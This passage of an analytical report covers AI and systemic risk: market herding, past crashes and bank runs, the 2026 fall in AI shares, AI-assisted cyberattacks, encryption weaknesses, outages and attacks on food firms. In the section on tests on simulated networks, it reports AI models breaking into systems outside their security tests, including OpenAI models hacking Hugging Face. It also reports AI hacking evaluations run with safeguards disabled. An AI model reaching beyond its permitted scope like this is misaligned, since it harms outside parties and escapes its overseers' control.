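The models in the main experiments are old. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, and the European Central Bank study used a DeepSeek model from 2025. Newer models would probably make fewer simple mistakes, as the test with the colours suggests, although Joo and colleagues found that several recent models still over-ordered in a simulated supply chain. Newer models might also take earlier trades into account, and so herd when doing so is profitable. Better reasoning could help investors in a healthy fund agree to stay, but it could also help speculators coordinate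 a bubble.

The best test of whether AI agents herd would use real trades. Economists already measure herding by checking whether investors end up on the same side of a trade more often than chance would explain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied this measure, or any similar one, to live trading by AI agents. One obstacle, as Goldstein points out, is that researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. Anand and colleagues want regulators to require firms to report what type of AI they use and how they trained it. A regulator could then use those reports and the trading records to check whether firms with similar systems buy and sell together.

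## What past crashes, bank runs and the 2026 fall in AI shares show

Autonomous AI agents caused none of the best-known financial shocks since 2010. Simple automation drove two of them, and people drove most of the rest. In the largest, which began in October 2026, AI shares fell as investors sold them.

| Event | Who or what drove it | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Trading programs with simple rules, in a nervous market | Little or none |
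| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Faulty software that sent orders to exchanges | None |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Depositors moving money online | None |
| Fake Pentagon explosion, May 2023 | Traders reacting to a false picture | Probably produced the picture |
| False tariff headline, April 2025 | Traders reacting to a misreported interview | None known |
| Fall in AI shares, from October 2026 | Mostly people, with extra selling by funds that follow rules | AI companies' shares fell |

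### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Most of the sudden part of the fall reversed within about 20 minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took nearly five months to explain it. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 18 May, and the full findings followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

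Bad economic news from Europe had worried traders all day. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

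This rule is flawed because high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no new buyers have arrived. The official report describes something similar.

| New York time | What happened |
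|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders are among the first buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Those traders sell what they have bought, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
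| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall from contracts to shares. Many market makers withdrew, leaving only placeholder orders at extreme prices, so some shares sold for a cent and others for nearly $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below earlier levels.

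The cause is still in dispute. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". The official report did not name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). CME Group, which owns the exchange, defended the orders as legitimate and pointed out that they made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran.

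The timing partly supports this defence. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, mostly while the price was rising. So the same kind of selling did far less harm once buyers had returned.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have added to the selling pressure during the crash of 6 May 2010, but he used the same trick on many other days when the market didn't crash.

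Regulators responded with circuit breakers for individual shares and a ban on placeholder orders. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send to exchanges.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, broke that rule and lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one of eight servers. Knight was updating the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to that server, and nobody checked.

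That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When 212 customer orders with this signal reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders to the market long after it had filled the original orders.

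Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge holdings building up but couldn't tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

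Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. At the average pace of those trades, an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted them after about one second.

Prices soon recovered, but the error pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Outside investors put in about $400 million within days of the error, and Knight merged with a rival the following year.

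The Knight case is better evidence about supervision than about how AI would trade, because Knight's software did not learn or make judgements. The rule on automatic limits had been in force for a year, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A bank using an AI agent could make the same mistakes, and there might be no faulty line of code for its engineers to find. An automatic limit on orders would still protect the bank, because it works whatever causes the mistaken orders.

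### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of withdrawals

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mainly technology companies and their investors. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and requested about $100 billion more for the following morning.

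Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion in deposits in the ten days before regulators closed it in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank, which had slightly less in deposits, lost more than twice that amount in a single day.

Online banking made this speed possible, but other things contributed. Deposit insurance covered only about 6% of the bank's deposits, so most of the money was at risk if the bank failed. Many customers also had the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. A bank with a million insured households would probably have lost its deposits much more slowly, even if they all had the same app.

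Californian regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, before customers could withdraw most of the additional $100 billion. Two days later the US government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds, so that they could raise cash without selling the bonds at a loss. Some runs continued, and First Republic Bank failed on 1 May, but the panic did not bring down the banking system.

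Danielsson and Uthemann's theory assumes that AI traders get out in time more often than people do. People were already quick enough to destroy Silicon Valley Bank in about a day and a half. AI agents could still make a run more dangerous by continuing it overnight, though no bank has yet experienced this. The authorities used the night of 9 March to prepare the bank's closure, but agents with access to instant payments could have kept withdrawing until morning.

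### False news

On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with an AI image generator, spread on Twitter, partly through an account that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes. The local fire department confirmed there had been no explosion.

Ten years earlier, hackers had done more damage without AI. In April 2013 they took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 briefly lost about 0.9%, or about $136 billion in value. The one-sentence post was less elaborate than the 2023 picture, but it came from a source that traders trusted.

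An apparently honest mistake moved prices much further. On 7 April 2025 share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. An interviewer asked Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett didn't commit himself. Posts on X turned this into a headline that Trump was considering one, and the broadcaster CNBC and then the news agency Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning but was briefly up 3.4% before the White House called the report fake news and prices fell again. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, and the index rose 9.5%.

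So the realism of a fake seems to matter less than who reports it and how much would change if it were true. AI makes convincing fakes easy to make, but a forger still needs a trusted account or a careless news organisation to spread them. This could change if more trading programs read social media directly. In the simulation described earlier, a trading program made money by misleading another one in this way.

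Somebody with authority could dispel all three false stories by denying them within minutes. A rumour that a bank is short of cash is harder to dispel, because the bank's own denial may not convince anyone and the rumour can become true if enough depositors act on it.

### The fall in AI shares

In the 2026 fall in AI shares, investors were reacting to real doubts about how much AI companies would earn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Shortly before the US midterm elections on 3 November, hedge funds sold as many AI shares in five trading days as they had added, on balance, since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*.

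The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made the fall in AI shares worse. US shares as a whole rose the day after the vote, but the rally was very short-lived (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow data centre construction, and UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk. The 100 largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times, 2026, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*).

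A $2.5 trillion fall in market value doesn't take $2.5 trillion out of anyone's bank account. *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (Sunny K S, 2026) explains that if a company has a billion shares and the price drops by $10, its market value falls by $10 billion but its cash stays the same. The loss matters to the financial system mainly when someone has borrowed against the shares or the company planned to raise money by selling new ones.

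By 23 November the Nasdaq 100 was 19.8% below its October peak and the S&P 500 was down 12%. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lost 48%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. Shares then partly recovered, but on 27 November the S&P 500 was still on course for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). A week later the index was at almost the same level. Technology shares fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

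### Who sold

The Bank of England concluded in November that some hedge funds had amplified the fall by cutting their leverage. Its July report had already found that leverage in equity markets had risen significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). US hedge funds that bet on some shares rising and others falling cut their net exposure from 47% to 42% of their own money in a single trading session, according to Morgan Stanley. In the first week of November, hedge funds worldwide reduced risk faster than at any time in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*.

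Part of the selling was automated. Goldman Sachs estimated that commodity trading advisers, which are funds that trade by computerised rules, sold $57 billion of shares in about a month. These funds typically buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Their selling adds to a fall whatever started it, and the rules don't have to use AI.

However, people seem to have led the selling. In Asia outside China and Hong Kong, most of it came from fund managers who choose shares by studying companies. Funds that trade using mathematical models bought shares to reduce their bets on falling prices. Some of those models probably use machine learning, and published data don't show which trades were theirs. But the Bank of England attributes the fall to borrowing and changed views about AI investment.

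Hedge funds survived the week to 20 November even though Nvidia's shares fell 23%. They lost a little over 3%, their worst weekly loss since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. By then Goldman's clients had cut their leverage to a five-year low, which should leave fewer forced sellers if share prices fall again. This applies only to shares, since the Bank of England reports that hedge funds' leverage in UK government bonds remains high.

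### South Korean funds that must sell after a fall

South Korea's stock market depends heavily on two makers of memory chips, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, so it followed US technology shares down. On 6 November the main index, the KOSPI, fell so fast that the exchange halted trading about three minutes after the opening. It was the exchange's tenth such halt of the year, according to Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The index was down 8.55% at 9:08 a.m., according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026), and closed down 6.02%, according to Park's *Black Friday* (2026). On 29 July it had been down more than 10% at one point, according to EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026).

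The Bank of England found evidence in South Korea that leveraged exchange-traded funds can deepen falls in share prices. Ordinary investors buy and sell shares in these funds on an exchange, and a typical fund promises twice the daily return of an index. Suppose a fund has £100 million of investors' money and so holds £200 million of shares. If the index falls 6%, the fund loses £12 million, leaving £88 million of investors' money and £188 million of shares. To keep its promise for the next day, it must hold twice £88 million, or £176 million, so it has to sell £12 million of shares, just as a hedge fund must sell when its lender limits its leverage.

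Funds that promise twice the opposite of the index's return also have to sell when the index falls. With £100 million, such a fund starts with a £200 million bet on a fall. After the index drops 6%, its investors have £112 million, so the bet should grow to £224 million. But lower prices have shrunk the bet to £188 million, so the fund must sell another £36 million to enlarge it. Investors betting on a rise and investors betting on a fall therefore both cause selling when the index drops. Both types of fund buy after a rise, so they exaggerate recoveries too.

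These funds herd by design, even without a shared AI model. Their trades are unusually easy to predict, because the funds publish their promises and anyone can calculate what they will have to trade. Other traders can prepare to buy, although they can also sell first and make the fall worse. If many AI agents followed a shared but undisclosed strategy, other traders couldn't do this calculation.

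### Companies that finance their own customers

A fall in share prices is more dangerous if it leads to losses on loans. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half of the money would come from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

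The largest cloud companies will issue at least $305 billion of bonds in 2026 and account for about 8% of the year's bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The share is considerably higher when the Bank includes other companies in the AI business.

A 10% fall in the value of all $305 billion would cost bondholders about $30 billion, little more than 1% of what the Nasdaq 100 lost on 5 November. But shareholders can bear a large loss without anyone defaulting, while a much smaller loss could cause a bank or fund to fail if it has borrowed heavily to lend to AI companies.

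So far the strain is mostly on weaker borrowers. CoreWeave rents out computing power and has borrowed heavily to build data centres. On 5 November the cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default for five years reached a record of about $1.27 million a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. The same insurance for Intel, a larger and older company that makes chips, cost about $150,000 a year, also a record.

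Circular financing makes such risks harder to see. In these arrangements one AI company finances another, which then buys from it directly or through a third. Here is a simple version:

1. A chipmaker pays £10 billion for shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer spends the £10 billion on computing power from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company borrows another £5 billion from a bank and buys £15 billion of chips from the chipmaker.

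The chipmaker can report £15 billion of sales, although £10 billion of this came from its own money and the rest from a bank loan. No member of the public has yet paid for an AI service. Investors may see the sales as proof of demand and push up the chipmaker's share price, which would make it easier for the company to finance its next customer.

This arrangement is sound if the developer's own customers eventually pay enough. Manufacturers have long lent money to their buyers, and a new industry may need several years of investment before it earns much. But if the revenue doesn't arrive, the developer stops renting computers and the cloud company can't repay the bank. The chipmaker loses its sales and the value of its £10 billion stake. A bank that examined only the cloud company would have seen a signed contract with a large customer, and might not have known that the customer's money came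 from the chipmaker.

Investors therefore need to watch revenue from outside the loop. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. Shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to their lowest in more than three years.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has pointed out that the big AI companies, unlike the internet companies whose shares collapsed in 2000, already bring in more cash than they spend on running their businesses. That cash protects holders of the large cloud companies' bonds better than it protects lenders to CoreWeave or to developers that still depend on new investment.

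### Why some falls reverse in minutes

The flash crash, the fake explosion and Knight's errors support the view that markets will absorb such shocks. In each case traders could soon tell that prices were wrong, so those with cash had a reason to buy. The 2026 fall lasted because investors had changed their minds about what AI companies would earn, so there was no obviously correct price to return to. The quick recoveries are therefore a reason to worry less about mistakes by trading programs, but not about a bust in AI investment.

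Even the 2026 fall had not become a financial crisis by early December. The Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited and that UK banks could keep lending in much worse conditions. It worries that a more severe fall could force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares. On 4 December, investors instead bought US government bonds for safety, and the yield on ten-year bonds dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but in such a large economy that change is too small to blame on the fall in share prices.

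These events are also a biased sample, because they leave out the days when automated trading absorbed a shock before anyone noticed. On the other hand, the authorities or outside investors rescued the market in several cases, so a good outcome doesn't prove that it would have recovered without help.

No past event shows how large numbers of autonomous AI agents would trade under stress. The closest is probably the 14 seconds in 2010 when high-frequency trading programs passed contracts back and forth. Those programs followed narrow instructions, and a five-second pause in trading was enough for other buyers to return. Agents that reason about each other's next move might use such a pause to spot a bargain, or they might all conclude that the others were about to sell.

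## AI-assisted attacks and outages at shared technology providers

Banks and food companies rent computers from the same few cloud companies, run the same operating systems and security software, and use the same kinds of encryption to check that a payment or an order is genuine. One failure could therefore stop card payments and supermarket deliveries at the same time. It might start with an attack, which AI can make cheaper, or with a supplier's mistake.

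In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and runs the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He warned that the most advanced AI could alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so weaken confidence in the whole financial system (FSB, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, and financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks, according to the FSB's press release (FSB, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he was especially worried about the small number of technology suppliers. Seers of Reuters writes that he called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for global finance.

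### What AI changes for an attacker

Breaking into a company's network used to take a skilled person a lot of time, so attackers chose their targets carefully. An AI agent can do much of this work faster and around the clock, and one person can run many copies of it. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rates it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC doesn't expect AI to change what attackers want.

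If AI makes attacks cheaper, the main effect is that smaller companies become worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs £20,000 and works one time in ten. It is profitable only against companies that would pay a ransom of more than £200,000. If AI cuts the cost to £200 and the success rate stays the same, any company that would pay more than £2,000 becomes a target. That includes most hauliers, cold stores and small brokers, which few skilled criminals would have bothered with before. AI can therefore make the food supply less safe even if it is no better at hacking than people.

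Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests for help with an attack, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it cheaply and disable its safeguards. These models keep improving, and the Bank of England expects attackers to use them to find weaknesses that many firms and suppliers share.

### Tests on simulated networks

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear. Better exploitation is dangerous even by itself, because companies leave many known flaws unfixed.

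The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether AI can break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network's designers had given it stronger security and had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

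GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network on its own in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. All 12 attempts were also on the same network, so they don't show how many real companies the model could break into. But if each attempt cost $50, an attacker who succeeded only once in 100 tries would pay $5,000 per success.

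AI agents have also broken into real systems that nobody meant them to attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means. In one case, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

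### More attacks since September

For most of 2026, the number of real attacks showed little sign of this ability. In September, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals had written to test defences. The same kind of software was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

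The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no abilities they couldn't already get elsewhere. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that attacks using later tools might be harder to spot. Its findings could be biased, because an agency that learns of attacks from their victims will miss the ones that nobody notices.

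On 5 December the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Critical infrastructure means services a country can't easily do without, and the US government counts food and finance among them. A month earlier, the NCSC's chief had expected AI-powered attacks on such services in Britain within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The FBI's warning suggests such attacks may come sooner. But attackers who target a power company may fail to break into its systems, or may break in without cutting off the power.

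### Weaknesses in the encryption itself

A weakness in an encryption method affects everyone who uses that method, however careful they are, whereas most attacks exploit a mistake in one company's software or settings.

Encryption keeps messages secret and makes digital signatures possible, which let a bank check who sent a payment instruction and whether anyone has changed it. Both depend on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve without the right key. For payments and food, forged signatures would probably do more damage than stolen secrets. With forged signatures, a criminal might send payments in a bank's name or disguise harmful software as a genuine update for a warehouse. In November 2026 the Bank of England included AI's use against encryption among the things that could undermine trust in financial contracts and transactions.

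This risk became less hypothetical a few weeks later. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that both had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods used online, each through its own tests of unreleased models. AI did not create these weaknesses, which have been part of the methods' mathematics from the start. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

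They also said that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward their switch to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives organisations until about 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The companies know what they found, so their hurry may be a bad sign. But they are also obvious targets and can replace software more easily than a bank with 30-year-old systems.

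US officials had already warned about the discoveries (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and British officials had also commented on them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

| Who | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) | 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
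| The NSA in a separate notice | 2 December | A significant threat, so the most sensitive US networks should speed up their switch immediately |
| The UK's NCSC | 3 December | The discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use, but there is no immediate threat |

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two US statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements may be about different information. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, which matters for military secrets but not for past grocery orders. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

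A code can also have a serious weakness that attackers can't yet use. Suppose breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker has a billion computers that each perform a billion steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would make the attack 268 million times faster, but it would still take about 40,000 years. A second shortcut of the same size would reduce that to about 80 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. One more shortcut could make an impractical attack practical, so officials can see no immediate threat and still want companies to hurry.

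Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that on 3 December experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement confirmed weaknesses but didn't describe a working attack. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

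Bitcoin's price fell sharply amid the news, Bloomingbit also reported. On 5 December it rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with digital signatures, and the companies did not say whether their findings affect the mathematics behind those signatures. Investors therefore reacted to a weakness that they couldn't assess and that no one is known to have used. Bitcoin's owners are easier to frighten than a bank's customers, because no central authority can reverse a theft. But a bank would also find it hard to dispel a rumour about its encryption, because it can't honestly promise that its systems are safe if nobody has told it which algorithms are weak.

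Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the secrecy also makes people panic because they lack solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. The argument for secrecy is that naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Without the name, companies can still prepare by listing the encryption they use and replacing the old methods, but they can't tell which system to fix first.

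### Outages without an attacker

The best example of a shared failure so far was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, so they couldn't download the fix and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

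The damage was large because big organisations owned so many of these computers. In Australia, checkouts failed at Woolworths and Coles supermarkets, and customers of some banks had trouble making payments. The London Stock Exchange's news service stopped, though share trading continued. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. That estimate covers only the largest US companies, so the worldwide total was higher. Still, most banks and shops recovered within days, and no general shortage of food or cash followed.

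An attacker with CrowdStrike's access to customers' computers could do more harm than the 2024 outage did. CrowdStrike explained how to fix the computers, while an attacker could choose the busiest shopping week, damage the backups and strike again during the repairs. The outage is therefore good evidence of how far one supplier's failure can spread, but a deliberate one would probably last longer.

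In November 2026, the Bank of England cited more recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft. Its record gives no figures for their length or cost and does not attribute them to AI. They are relevant because using AI makes firms more dependent on the same providers.

Renting from two cloud providers gives a bank less protection if its systems on both depend on the same software. Suppose each cloud is out of service for 0.1% of the year, or almost nine hours. If the clouds fail independently and the bank can switch between them instantly, it will lose service for only about 30 seconds a year. But if it runs the same security software on both, a faulty update can stop all of its computers at once. A supermarket might have a similar problem if its main and backup tills relied on the same payment company.

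AI could also cause more outages indirectly, by increasing the number of security updates that companies need to install. The NCSC expects a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more software flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Every update has a small chance of breaking something. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a company that installs 100 updates a year has about a 1% chance of a breakdown, but one that installs 1,000 has almost a 10% chance. CrowdStrike's customers could not test its faulty update on a few computers first. When a company can test an update this way, the delay gives attackers more time to use the flaw it fixes.

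### How much defenders gain

Defenders can use the same AI, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. The makers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the cloud, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Bank of England has set up a forum where the most important UK financial firms with access to advanced AI models can share what they learn.

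Encryption may benefit too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July 2026 to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The finding affected no live system. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could not be a better time for AI to learn to break codes, because the world is just now choosing replacements for the old ones. But encryption will benefit only if some of the hard mathematical problems it relies on withstand this testing. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed that research and remained confident in the standards.

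Dave Chismon of the NCSC, like the FSB in 2024, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short run, because he thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell defensive tools and could profit from the warning, but it agrees with the NCSC's own forecasts.

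Finding flaws sooner also helps a company only if it installs the fixes in time. If attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a food company installs the fix in 15 days, the company is safe from that flaw. If AI reduces the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 13 days, even though its own security is no worse. A large bank may be able to update its systems overnight, but a cold store that has to stop its refrigeration controllers to update them may wait for months.

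The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it has seen. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will soon make hacking catastrophic, since companies already know how to close most of the gaps. But an attack on a supermarket chain needs only one gap, and criminals disrupted both Marks and Spencer and Co-op in 2025. A shop's own security also can't prevent a failure at the cloud company that runs its ordering system. The shop can only prepare to take orders and payments some other way until the service returns.

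## Attacks on food companies and the 2026 refrigeration campaign

In the best-known attacks on food companies before October 2026, criminals disabled computers to get money, and the food stayed edible. The hackers who attacked refrigeration systems across Europe that autumn spoiled food. Nobody has shown that any of these attacks depended on AI, but they are the best evidence of how food companies cope when their digital systems fail.

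### Four companies that lost their computers

In 2021 JBS, the world's largest meat company, shut plants in the United States, Canada and Australia after a ransomware attack, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. In 2025 attackers disrupted Marks and Spencer, the Co-op and United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler and the main supplier to the supermarket chain Whole Foods.

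| Company | Start | What stopped | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS | 30 May 2021 | Slaughterhouses and packing plants | About 4 days | $11 million ransom |
| Marks and Spencer | April 2025 | Online orders and normal stock systems | 46 days for online orders | About £300 million of profit before insurance, by its first estimate |
| Co-op | Late April 2025 | Stock ordering | About 2 weeks | £206 million of sales |
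| UNFI | 5 June 2025 | Electronic ordering and many deliveries | About 3 weeks | $350–400 million of sales |

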